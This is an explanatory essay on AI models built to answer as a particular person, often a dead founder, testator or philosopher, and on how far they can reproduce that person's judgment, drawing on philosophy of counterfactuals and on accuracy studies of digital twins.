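# Can an AI model stand in for one person's judgment after they are gone?

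## What a model of a person is and what is asked of it after a death

A person model is a language model set up to answer questions as one named person would. That person, called the represented person, may be alive or dead. Builders work from the record, which consists of letters, speeches, votes, interviews, messages and any other evidence the person left. Start-ups sell person models to mourners, executives offer models of themselves to their staff, and Panasonic has built one of its founder, who died in 1989.

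These models are interesting because they can be asked questions that the person never answered on the record. For example, a model of a company's late founder is tempting when the company wants his view of a product invented after he died. The company doesn't need a model to learn what he thought about pricing if his speech on pricing is in the archive.

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the program predicts an enormous amount of text well. They then adjust the weights further so that it follows instructions. To write an answer, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The base model is this general model before anyone has adapted it to a particular person. Its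 answers already express opinions. If asked whether a firm should lay people off in a recession, it will produce a fluent, sensible-sounding view that is not any particular person's.

A language model picks its words partly by chance. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) points out that a model of a dead person can therefore give different answers to the same question under identical conditions. This hardly matters in small talk, but heirs who want a ruling on a disputed clause would at least have to ask many times and see how much the answers vary.

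### Four ways to make a model answer as someone

The simplest method is to describe the person in the prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a basic example, in which the people represented were survey participants. The prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, began "You are roleplaying as the following person", followed by a description that the researchers assembled from attributes such as gender, age, politics, religion, education and household income. The prompt could also include the participant's earlier answers to other questions, and it told the model not to hedge or speak in generalities. That instruction deserves some suspicion, because a few demographic facts do not contain a specific opinion on most subjects. When the model produces one, it comes from what the base model learned about how people of that sort tend to think.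 Naming a famous person gives the model more to draw on, since the base model's training text probably included the person's speeches and what admirers and enemies wrote about them.

A retrieval system searches the person's documents for passages that bear on the question, and the strictest version returns only those passages. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made from the papers of his late father Fred, and which replies only in exact quotations. StoryFile, a commercial service, does something similar with video. People record answers while alive, and the system later picks the recording that best fits a viewer's question. Such systems cannot invent a sentence, so they can answer a new question only with the closest existing remark. They can still mislead by matching a real sentence to a question the speaker never had in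 mind.

Most people who want advice from a model want more than that. In a common extension, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software copies the retrieved passages into the prompt and the base model composes a new answer from them. A reader can check the passages, but Kozlovski and colleagues note that this can show only that the texts support an answer, not that the person would have given it. Although the passages come from the person, how the answer weighs conflicting passages or handles a subject they don't cover depends on the base model.

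An archive contains only what somebody happened to write down. An interviewer can ask about the rest, and the third method puts the transcript of a long interview into the prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the researchers placed a participant's transcript, along with expert reflections on it, ahead of a set of multiple-choice survey questions. The model had to work in steps:

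1. Describe the kind of person who would choose each option.
2. Consider why this participant might choose it.
3. Reason about the choice.
4. Predict the participant's actual answer.

Here the model makes a forecast about somebody else, whereas in the roleplay prompt it was told to perform in the first person. A model making a forecast can report that the evidence is thin, which it can't do when it is playing a role and has been told not to hedge. The interview method gathers more from the person than a description does, and in their own words. But it needs the person's cooperation, so it can't be used for anyone who died before somebody thought to interview them.

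Further training, or fine-tuning, continues the model's original training on the person's own words, changing its weights so that it produces text more like theirs. In an early and well-known case, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in an accident. She released the bot to the public in 2016, before today's large models existed. Because this training rewards predicting the next word, the model should readily pick up a person's turns of phrase and habitual topics. It can learn their convictions only as far as the texts express them, and messages between friends may contain more everyday plans than convictions. A user also cannot trace a sentence from a fine-tuned model back to the letter or message behind it, as they can with retrieval.

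Builders often combine these methods, and press reports tend to call any of them "training", so it can be hard for outsiders to tell how much of a given model comes from the person. With every method, the base model contributes more to an answer the further the question is from the person's record, and readers can't tell this from the prose. Even with a large personal archive, as Kozlovski and colleagues observe, models extrapolate beyond their data, and they can state a falsehood as confidently as a fact.

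### Comfort and consultation

Most public attention has gone to models for the bereaved. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*, from July 2026, describes start-ups that use emails, photos and voice recordings to let family and friends keep interacting with someone who has died. In the best-known case, Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. Questions about this use mostly concern whether the conversations ease grief or prolong it. Accuracy matters too, but the mourner usually knew the dead person well and can notice when the simulation gets something wrong.

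Consultation is different because someone asks the model what to do, and the consequences often fall on people who never met the represented person and cannot tell a good imitation from a bad one. Kozlovski and colleagues capture part of this difference by sorting models of the dead by purpose. A "griefbot" helps a user cope with loss, while a "legacy avatar" continues some part of a person's life's work and a "political avatar" promotes a cause.

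The same software can serve both purposes, and users drift from one to the other. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) worry about mourners who begin to make life decisions "because my AI mom said so".

A convincing likeness of a person is also little evidence that a model can reproduce their judgment. In 2025 an Arizona court heard a victim impact statement from an AI rendering of Christopher Pelkey, whom a driver had killed in a road-rage shooting. The avatar spoke of forgiveness, and the judge said he loved it. Pelkey's sister, who may well have known his mind better than any software could, reportedly wrote the script. The AI therefore supplied a face and a voice, but the judgment about what he would have said was hers.

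### The founder, the maker of a will and the lawmaker

Three kinds of people leave behind decisions that others must go on interpreting, and each would face different questions.

Panasonic announced a model of its founder, Konosuke Matsushita, in November 2024, thirty-five years after his death. According to Bloomberg (2024), the company drew on his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings, and developed the model with the Matsuo Institute, an affiliate of the University of Tokyo. Panasonic said it did so because fewer and fewer people who had trained under him remained. Passing on his philosophy is a modest aim, close to what a museum does, but Panasonic also hopes to develop the model until it can help make business decisions. The company would then ask it questions such as whether to sell a division or close a plant in a bad year.

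The published sample does not help anyone judge whether the avatar is ready to use. Fortune's *Japan’s ‘god of management’ has come back as an AI avatar* (2024) describes a demonstration in which someone asked whether living a good life meant living long. The avatar replied, "The secret to a good life is to remember the spirit of youth," and added some words about being lively and full of hope. Matsushita might have said this, but so might many other people, and very probably the base model without any of his material. An answer is evidence that a model has captured someone only where that person would have answered differently from most people.

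A woman's will may not cover events she didn't foresee. A charity she named may have closed, or a house may have become worth ten times the other bequests, and her heirs may disagree about what she would have wanted. Morris and Brubaker suggest that a model of the dead person might one day arbitrate such disputes. There may be little record of her views, since private people leave fewer speeches than industrialists do, and the people who hold her letters may stand to gain from how the will is interpreted.

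People would ask a lawmaker's model about laws that bind strangers. They might ask whether a statute covers a machine its drafters had never heard of, or how a dead senator would have voted on a bill now before the chamber. The first question is about the meaning of words already enacted, and the second is about a new choice. Morris and Brubaker give an example from religious law, in which an Orthodox Jew might debate with models of Talmudic scholars whether the dietary rules permit pork grown in a laboratory. The scholars left an extensive record of how they reasoned but wrote nothing about this case.

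### Models of people who can still object

Some people already consult AI models of living people. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built an AI agent with Anthropic's model Claude and gave it his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications. At first he used it to help draft texts. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) recounts that he then opened it to his staff of more than 1,000, who can try an idea on the model before they bring it to him. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double but found that they wanted to meet him. A start-up called Sensay plans to model employees who are leaving, so that the models can serve as a kind of consultant afterwards. That is closer to the founder's case, because the person will have left by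 the time the model is consulted.

Toridoll Holdings, which runs the Japanese noodle chain Marugame Seimen, has a "President AI" of its founder, Takaya Awata, and already uses it in product development. News On Japan's *Marugame Seimen Introduces President AI*, from September 2026, describes a small test in which Awata and the model both answered a question about what customers expect from the chain. Awata mentioned the atmosphere of a noodle-making workshop and something like a traditional Japanese scene. The model's longer answer described "a living udon experience that can only be found here" and also mentioned the workshop. Awata said the model had covered everything he had left out.

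This is a weak test of accuracy. It consists of one question on the most familiar subject in the company, and the judge was Awata, who had just heard an answer more polished than his own and may have adopted it. But Awata could at least have rejected the answer, which a founder can't do after he dies. The people who might reject it for him have to rely on their own memories or on the same record that went into the model.

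### Who made it, how it speaks and whether it changes

Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new content in character. A model that acts for a living person is a "generative clone", which becomes a ghost when the person dies. Morris and Brubaker list seven dimensions along which designs can vary, including physical embodiment and whether the subject is a human or a pet. Four of these matter a good deal for consultation.

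Provenance means who made the model. A person may create their own while planning for death, or a third party, such as a relative, an employer, an estate or a stranger, may make it with or without the person's permission. Matsushita's model was made by a third party, a company with an obvious interest in its output. Whoever builds a model also chooses which documents go in, so a board could greatly distort the model's version of its founder's views without forging any documents.

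Several parties can therefore model the same person. Two heirs could each commission a model of their mother and come to the hearing with opposite answers.

Another choice is whether the model speaks as the dead person or about them. Morris and Brubaker call these designs "reincarnation" and "representation", and they differ in details like pronouns and tense. A representation might say "He would probably have opposed the merger", which is a forecast, so a listener may ask how likely it is, while a reincarnation might say "I oppose the merger", which sounds like a vote. The forecast seems clearly better for a board or a court, but people may not treat it as a forecast in practice. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), participants tried both designs and found reincarnation more compelling and sometimes unsettling. Some of them treated the representation as if it were the person,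 despite the design cues.

The last of the four is whether the model stays frozen or evolves. Morris and Brubaker use the example of parents who model a dead child: a static model always remains a child, while an evolving one might age. They treat this separately from whether the model receives new information, because a model can take in news of a wedding or an election without any planned change of character. A model consulted for advice can hardly do without news, since a model of a founder with no information after 1989 could not advise on the present. It is hard to add new facts while keeping the person's values fixed, and to decide which moment of their life those values should come from.

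### Accuracy and authority

Suppose a model of a dead founder correctly predicted that he would have refused to sell a division. The board could accept the prediction and still sell, just as it could have if he were alive, retired and opposed to the sale. Evidence can help show whether the model is accurate, at least in principle. Whether its answer should settle the decision is a separate question of authority, which depends on who holds the power to decide and why, not on how well the model does on tests.

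Awata separates his model's accuracy from its authority in his own company. He thinks well of its answers but still tells his staff that "the person themselves makes the conclusion". A model could also have authority without being accurate. If a woman's will required her trustees to follow whatever her model says, and a court upheld the clause, the model's answers would bind them because she had signed the will, even if the model predicted her badly. And a model might correctly predict how a dead senator would have voted on every bill for a decade, but the senator's successor would still hold the seat and cast the vote.

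## What the model should be faithful to

Scoring a model of a dead senator or founder requires first defining a correct answer. People use "what he would have said" to mean different things. A novelist who imitates a dead author's prose, a biographer who summarises his beliefs and a widow who says he would have changed his mind by now are all trying to be true to him, but they may well disagree. Fidelity means agreement between a model's answer and a stated target, and there are at least five possible targets.

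An invented case helps separate them. A publisher owned a group of weekly newspapers in a rural county. In 2004 she signed a deed setting up a trust "to support local newspapers", and she died five years later, leaving thirty years of editorials, letters and interviews. These documents show that she cared about her printers' jobs, about keeping townspeople informed, and about newspapers being independent of the government. Since then, the last printed weekly in one of her towns has closed, and a free news site funded by the town council has replaced it. The site has asked the trust for money to expand. The trustees have a person model built from her documents and want to ask it what to do.

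While she was alive, every weekly that survived served all her concerns. It kept printers in work, told people the news and supported itself through sales and advertising. The site informs people, but it employs no printers and depends on the council.

### Five targets

1. The person's style. The model succeeds if readers who know the person's writing cannot tell its sentences from theirs.
2. Their recorded opinions. Where the record contains an answer to the question, the model gives that answer. Where the record contains none, this target requires no verdict at all.
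3. Their snapshot verdict. The model gives the answer the person would have given on a stated date, with the knowledge, beliefs and values they had then.
4. Their values applied to new facts. The model keeps what the person cared about on the snapshot date, and how much, but replaces their factual beliefs with correct ones.
5. Their considered view. The model gives the answer the person would reach after learning everything relevant and thinking it over without mistakes, even if their values changed on the way.

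Suppose the publisher wrote short, sarcastic editorials. A model faithful only to her style could write a sarcastic refusal or a sarcastic approval, and a former editor might be convinced that either was hers. Such a model would be worse than useless to the trustees, because her style would make either verdict more convincing.

Her record contains an editorial against council advertising, a promise to her printers and a speech about towns where nobody attends council meetings. A model faithful only to her recorded opinions could reproduce all of these, but it could not answer a question about a council-funded news site, because she never gave an opinion on one. Even recorded opinions can conflict. If she opposed council advertising in 1985 and accepted it during a recession in 1991, the builder needs a date or a rule for choosing between the two opinions.

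For the snapshot verdict, take the week in 2004 when she signed the deed. Her papers were profitable and she thought that internet news was a hobby for students. If someone had asked her that week, she would very probably have said no. That answer rests partly on a bad forecast, but it is still the faithful one, because a snapshot includes a person's mistakes. (What the word "newspapers" meant to an ordinary reader of the deed is a separate matter, which lawyers call public meaning.)

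An accurate prediction of someone's mistake is sometimes not what anyone wants. One reply to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the website LessWrong about how an AI might work out what people want, describes a man about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model predicts that he will drink it. The reply proposes separating his values from his beliefs, correcting the beliefs and running the decision again, so that the model chooses water. But it also notes that a model accurate enough to predict real human decisions would be messy, and that it would be hard to extract a tidy set of values from it.

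The publisher's case shows how hard the extraction can be. The presses are now gone and no grant will bring them back, so print jobs no longer affect the decision. It depends on whether she cared more about informed townspeople or about independence from government. Suppose, crudely, that she gave each concern a weight and approved of any project with a positive total. Each project she backed in her lifetime, such as a new press, scored +1 on all three concerns, so she would have approved it whatever the weights were. The council's site scores 0 for jobs, +1 for information and −1 for independence. If her weights were 0.2 for jobs, 0.5 for information and 0.3 for independence, the total is 0.2 and she approves. If the last two weights were swapped, the total is −0.2 and she refuses.

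Thirty years of decisions fit both sets of weights equally well. Statisticians have the same difficulty separating two causes that always occur together. More documents of the same kind won't help, but a single letter in which the publisher turned down a useful grant because it came from the council would help a great deal. Without such a letter, the model will still produce an answer, using weights from the base model. She may also have treated independence as a rule she would never trade for anything, rather than weighing it at all, and her record would fit that too.

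The considered view allows the weight a person gives each consideration to change. A publisher who had studied every publicly funded newsroom, and thought about them for as long as she liked, might decide that her hostility to council money came from one quarrel with a mayor, or that it was the best thing about her papers. Nothing in her files shows which conclusion she would reach.

A trustee who already likes the site can therefore choose whichever target favors it. A snapshot of the person's views probably gives a no, while almost any answer can be presented as their considered view. The trustees should agree on the target before anyone asks the model.

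### How new the question is

The trustees will also ask the model questions that go beyond the record to different degrees. Some will be about new cases of a familiar subject. For example, the publisher never said whether the trust should buy a press for a weekly two towns away, but she bought several presses and explained why, so the model only needs to match the new case to those purchases.

Other questions depend on facts she never knew. She had not heard of ransomware, so the record doesn't cover whether the trust should pay to protect a weekly against it. The model has to get the new facts right and connect them to her concerns. In this case, all her concerns favor paying, since a newspaper that loses its files can't employ people, inform readers or stay independent.

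The hardest questions set a person's values against each other, and they don't have to involve anything modern. If the council had offered her a loan in 1990, she would have had to choose between expansion and independence, and the record would now be much more useful. The news site involves both such a conflict and new facts.

These grades matter when interpreting any test of a person model. Tests will tend to consist of new questions on familiar subjects, because those are easy to write and their answers are easy to check. A high score on them may be very weak evidence of how the model handles conflicts.

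### Dennett and DigiDan

A model can still go wrong on a familiar subject. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who died in 2024, let researchers build a model of him while he was still alive to answer the same questions. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now many generations old, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each one four times, without selecting the better answers. Then 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer to each question from the five.

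The experts picked Dennett's answer out of five 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts guessed blindly among all five whenever they didn't recognise Dennett's answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time. Karpus and Strasser (2025) note in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that people without a background in philosophy did no better than chance.

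These figures measure how well the model could pass for Dennett, not how often it agreed with him. An expert could reject an answer that matched Dennett's opinion because a sentence was clumsy, or choose a well-written answer whose opinion he never held. Schwitzgebel helped build the model, which the group named DigiDan. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), he thinks that it captured Dennett's content better than his style, because it lacked his wit, and that some of its answers were duds while others were quite like Dennett.

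One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts mistook an answer by DigiDan for Dennett's. In it, DigiDan agreed that we could, added that "some of the robots we've built already do", and cited the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Only 5 experts chose Dennett's own answer. He wrote that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby".

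In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for arguing that to have beliefs is just to behave in ways we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires and assuming rationality. He explicitly included chess computers. If the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose it believes its queen is in danger, then on this view it does believe that. He also liked to mention Rodney Brooks's robots. Late in life he became much more sceptical about AI and warned against "counterfeit people", but those writings were a small part of his work.

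DigiDan did well if its target was Dennett's recorded opinions, most of which support its answer, but it failed if the target was his verdict on the day of the test. The experts who chose its answer also missed that verdict, because they were matching paragraphs to the body of work they knew. An estate that asked a panel of scholars to approve a model would run the same risk, since scholars know the record best and may mark down a correct prediction that departs from it.

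Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time. "Average" seems the better word for DigiDan, because its training data mixed five decades of Dennett's writing and the old view filled more pages. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay suggested giving recent writing more weight. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that relying heavily on a small body of text can make a model's answers strange or unstable. Dennett wrote enough to make it worth trying, but most people don't, and the least material often comes from their last years.

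Re-weighting would also miss how Dennett changed his mind. Aaron Zimmerman, another reader, pointed out that Dennett did so by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. GPT-3 just continued the text. Current models can reason at length before they answer, so they could at least start from the old view and find objections to it. We would still need to show that the objections that persuaded Dennett would also persuade them, and at the same point.

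Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him, argues that such models face a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the thinker. A replica becomes more useful as it moves further from the thinker's own words, until its answers turn random or generic and no longer reflect the thinker. Sharma compares this trade-off to the one in software that recommends restaurants. Users don't want to hear only about places they already go to, or about places picked at random, and they might like a dial for how adventurous the suggestions should be.

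This describes the builder's choice well, but "fidelity" here means closeness to the existing text, which is only one of the possible targets. Measured against a snapshot verdict, a completely new answer can be perfectly faithful, and a real quotation can be unfaithful if the person no longer believed it. As the model moves away from the text, its answers become harder to check. The publisher's trustees would be alarmed by a dial set to "adventurous", because they want to know whether she would have been for or against something new, and the setting has no bearing on that.

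Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett agreed to the DigiDan project on the condition that no third party would have access to the model and that it would not outlive him. The researchers deleted it after his death.

### Whether there is a fact about what she would have said

DigiDan's builders could check its answer about robots because Dennett was there to give his own. The publisher's trustees can claim only that she would have said no if someone had asked her. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals, and they disagree about what makes one true.

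The best-known account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who worked on it separately around 1970. It uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when, among the worlds where A happens, C happens in all those closest to the actual world. To evaluate the claim about the publisher, we keep history as it was, change just enough for someone to put the question to her, and see what she answers. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity. He admitted that similarity is vague but thought this was appropriate, since counterfactuals are vague in the same way.

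The vagueness becomes serious when we move people out of their own time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's question of whether Julius Caesar, had he been in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Either answer can sound right. Someone talking about Caesar's brutality will say the bomb, imagining a Caesar who has learned about modern weapons, while someone talking about his choice of weapons may say catapults, imagining one who hasn't.

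With a person model, this choice turns up as a briefing. Somebody has to decide what the publisher learns about the world after 2009 before she gives her verdict, and each added fact can reverse it. The encyclopedia illustrates such reversals with a runner. If I were an Olympic athlete I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg I wouldn't have; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and my rivals were snails, I would have won after all. The publisher's verdict could go the same way:

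- Someone tells her only that a council is paying for a free news site, and she refuses to support it.
- They add that the last printed weekly has closed and that nobody else reports on the town, and she agrees to help.
- They add that the council leader has twice telephoned the editor to complain about a story, and she refuses again.

All three verdicts could be accurate predictions. Whoever writes the briefing may determine the result without changing the model. The definition of the target should therefore include the briefing, as in "her verdict as of June 2004, after reading these four pages".

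People sometimes imagine instead that the publisher never died. She would now be very old, she would have watched the presses close one by one, and her values might have shifted, as people's values do over a lifetime. Her opinion could differ from the one the publisher of 2004 would give after a briefing. "What would she say if she were here?" could refer to either version of her. Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient who can no longer decide face a similar ambiguity.

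Suppose the trustees fix a date and a briefing, and the case is still finely balanced. Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about what to say about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains their dispute with another of Quine's examples. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French?

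Lewis held that neither is true, because the two sorts of world are equally close to ours. As Hannikainen observes, Lewis must therefore deny that Bizet would have been Italian and also deny that he would not have been. If the publisher's case is balanced in the same way, "she would have approved" and "she would have refused" are both false, and the trustees can say only that she might have done either.

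Stalnaker defended conditional excluded middle, the principle that one or the other of the two claims must be true. In his view, "closest" can be made precise in several ways. Bizet is Italian on some of them and Verdi is French on others, so one of the two claims is true on each, though it is indeterminate which one. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, argues that this introduces vagueness for no good reason. He thinks the puzzle is purely epistemic and concerns which claims we have grounds to accept.

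The trustees don't need to resolve this, because a flat "yes" from the model would be an overstatement on each view. If Lewis or Stalnaker is right about a balanced case, there is no determinate yes for the model to find. If the only problem is the trustees' evidence, a determinate answer may exist, but they have no grounds for picking it.

A probability would often be the better target. Most people will say that a fair coin nobody flipped would have had a 50% chance of landing heads if flipped. (Stalnaker's side counts this in its favour, because the chances of heads and tails add up to 100%, leaving no chance that neither is true.) Similarly, a model could report that the publisher had about a 60% chance of refusing. Researchers could test many such forecasts on living people to see whether the 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time.

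Using probabilities also makes a more radical doubt less serious. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Even "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" fails, because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air would escape through the walls. By that standard, "she would have refused" is almost never true, but "she would very probably have refused" can be, and trustees routinely act on weaker claims than that.

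Many questions have clear answers. The publisher would not have wanted her trust to pay for a campaign to shut local newspapers, on any date and after any honest briefing. Stalnaker's treatment suggests that trustees can find such cases by putting the question to the model under several reasonable dates and briefings, and taking the verdict seriously only if it stays the same across all of them. I think trustees should do this routinely, but a steady verdict may mean either that the publisher had a settled view or that the base model has a bias that produces the same answer whatever the briefing contains.

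### The fully informed publisher

Telling her everything would avoid the need to choose a briefing. Philosophers have used this idea for a different purpose, to explain what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, motivates it with the case of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her miserable. On a full-information account, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew what each of her options would really be like. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who have developed or endorsed such views.

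Railton turned the informed self into an adviser. A fully informed publisher would not want to read a newspaper, because she would already know everything in it, but the real publisher could still benefit from reading one. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want her actual, ignorant self to want. These theories concern a person's own good, whereas the trust's money is for other people. But anyone who asks for the publisher's view "on full reflection" is asking the same imaginary adviser, so the objections to that adviser apply here too.

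Connie Rosati made two of these objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. The adviser must be able to sympathize with others to understand fully how the person hurts them when she points out their faults. If the person herself lacks that sympathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. The publisher's adviser would have to understand how the councillors think and feel, and might come to trust them. The publisher could reasonably reply that this adviser was no longer her. Norlin leaves open whether real people would ignore their advisers, because he regards it as an empirical question.

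Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could do the job. Suppose the choice is between living alert to other people's feelings and living stubbornly blind to them. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only by already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything this person is capable of knowing, Rosati herself might accept the result.

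Sobel had concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach was unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses several of his reasons. An adviser who must live two lives to compare them will be affected by the order she lives them in. If she forgets the first before starting the second, she can no longer compare them. After experiencing near perfection, she might also find an ordinary life so poor that the person living it would be better off dead. In the publisher's case, an adviser who knew the finest newspaper imaginable might see no point in rescuing a small-town weekly.

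The main reply in that discussion is that a computed adviser need not live through anything. It could compare abstract descriptions of the lives, with nothing to forget, and judge each improvement by what it would mean to the actual person. The reply also casts doubt on whether the adviser should feel the pull of every possible life. An addicted person's enthusiasm for heroin is no reason to give it to someone who isn't addicted. It would be better to judge possible futures by the values the person has now. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what made the considered view distinctive, because it mostly returns to applying existing values to new facts.

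David Enoch asked the more basic question of why anyone should idealise a person's desires at all. Replacing a watch's battery before reading the time makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a better battery would be pointless. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, improving them first looks like an attempt to reach an answer that somebody had already decided was right. Sobel replies that information gives her an accurate grasp of what she is choosing. Similarly, an ice-cream taster cleans her palate first so that she responds to the ice cream and not to toothpaste, and she can do this without believing that there is a correct favourite flavour.

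Sobel's reason supports telling the publisher what the site would be like, who would read it and how the council would pay. It gives much less support to making her more sympathetic or more philosophical before asking her. Informing her and changing her can't be separated completely, because vivid information sometimes changes what people want. A publisher who had spent a year in a town with no news might care less about where the money came from. But trustees can limit the briefing to what she could have absorbed in ordinary life. This is close to what Norlin suggests and to what Rosati calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is calm and aware of the available information.

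That choice also makes a test possible. A researcher can give a living newspaper owner a four-page briefing, ask whether she would fund the council's site, and compare her answer with her model's. No experiment can show whether a model describes a fully informed person correctly, because nobody has ever met one, and Sobel mentions the common complaint that we could know very little about what such a person would want.

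## How well models predict living people

Researchers can check a model of a living person against that person's own answers. They collect material from a volunteer, build a model from it, ask both the same questions and count how often the answers agree. Survey and marketing researchers have done much of this work because they hope to save the cost of questioning people, and they usually call the models "digital twins". Their volunteers are ordinary adults filling in questionnaires, which is very different from a founder deciding whether to close a plant. But if a model built from a long interview can't predict a volunteer's answers, one built from a dead person's speeches is unlikely to predict that person's judgment.

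### Keeping score

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test that used the interview method described earlier. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults, who each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life, politics, health and money. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the participants' responses. A new version, released in November 2026 under a new title, used Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the step-by-step prompt because it no longer made any difference to accuracy.

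No prompt included the answer the model had to predict. Some prompts included the person's other survey answers, but the researchers removed the question they were about to ask. They also didn't score 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, which left 150.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks exactly the option that the person picked. With the interview and the other survey answers in its prompt, Opus 5.5 scored 72.8%. For comparison, two baselines use no information about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 59.3%, and picking options at random scores 35.2%. Retest agreement, which is how often participants gave the same answer when asked again, was 79.5% after two weeks.

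There are two common ways to put these numbers together. One is to divide accuracy by retest agreement:

72.8 ÷ 79.5 = 92%

The other is to ask how much of the distance from the baseline to retest agreement the model covers:

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 67%

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Opus 5.5 scored 60.4% when the prompt contained only a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. That is 76% of retest agreement, but it closes only 1.1 points of a 20.2-point gap, or about 5%.

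| Predictor | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Person's own short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
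| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The ratio makes weak models look better than they are because it is measured from zero, and a model can score far above zero without any information about the person. Sellers of such models have an incentive to quote the ratio, so buyers should also ask for the baseline, which is the score a model gets without that information.

The figure most often cited from this study, 85%, is a ratio of this kind from the 2024 version, in which GPT-4o was given the interviews and the scoring still included the 27 overlapping questions. Given only demographics, it reached 71%. On the 150 questions that remain after the overlapping ones are removed, GPT-4o with demographics scored 56.2%, which is worse than predicting the most common answer for everybody.

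Retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. Suppose a man answers yes to some question 90% of the time, depending on his mood. His answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two yeses, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two noes). A model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, which is more often than his own earlier answer would be. A model that matches retest agreement therefore may not have captured everything about a person.

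The combined model was also more consistent than the people. When the researchers ran it twice for 200 participants, it repeated 95% of its survey answers, while those participants repeated 80% of theirs. Heirs who asked such a model the same question many times would probably get the same answer each time, even if it was wrong.

### What the interviews added

Interviews and survey answers were equally useful on average, but interviews did better on work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers did better on attitudes. The one-paragraph self-descriptions, which participants wrote as they might for a stranger, hardly helped and were less useful than a list of five demographic facts.

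When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, the model's accuracy fell by just over two points. Reducing the interviews to bullet points, which removed the person's way of talking, lowered it by less than one point. So accuracy depended much more on what people said than on how they said it. This is mildly encouraging for anyone working from minutes and notes, although a random fifth of an interview designed to cover a whole life still covers much of that life.

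Some of the accuracy comes from finding answers that participants have already given. A participant who mentions having been "on disability for about 17 years" has more or less answered a question about whether he has a supervisor at work. Other answers require more inference. One participant said "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and the researchers list this as a basis for inferring a view on the death penalty. That inference is reasonable, but it will be wrong for progressives who support the death penalty.

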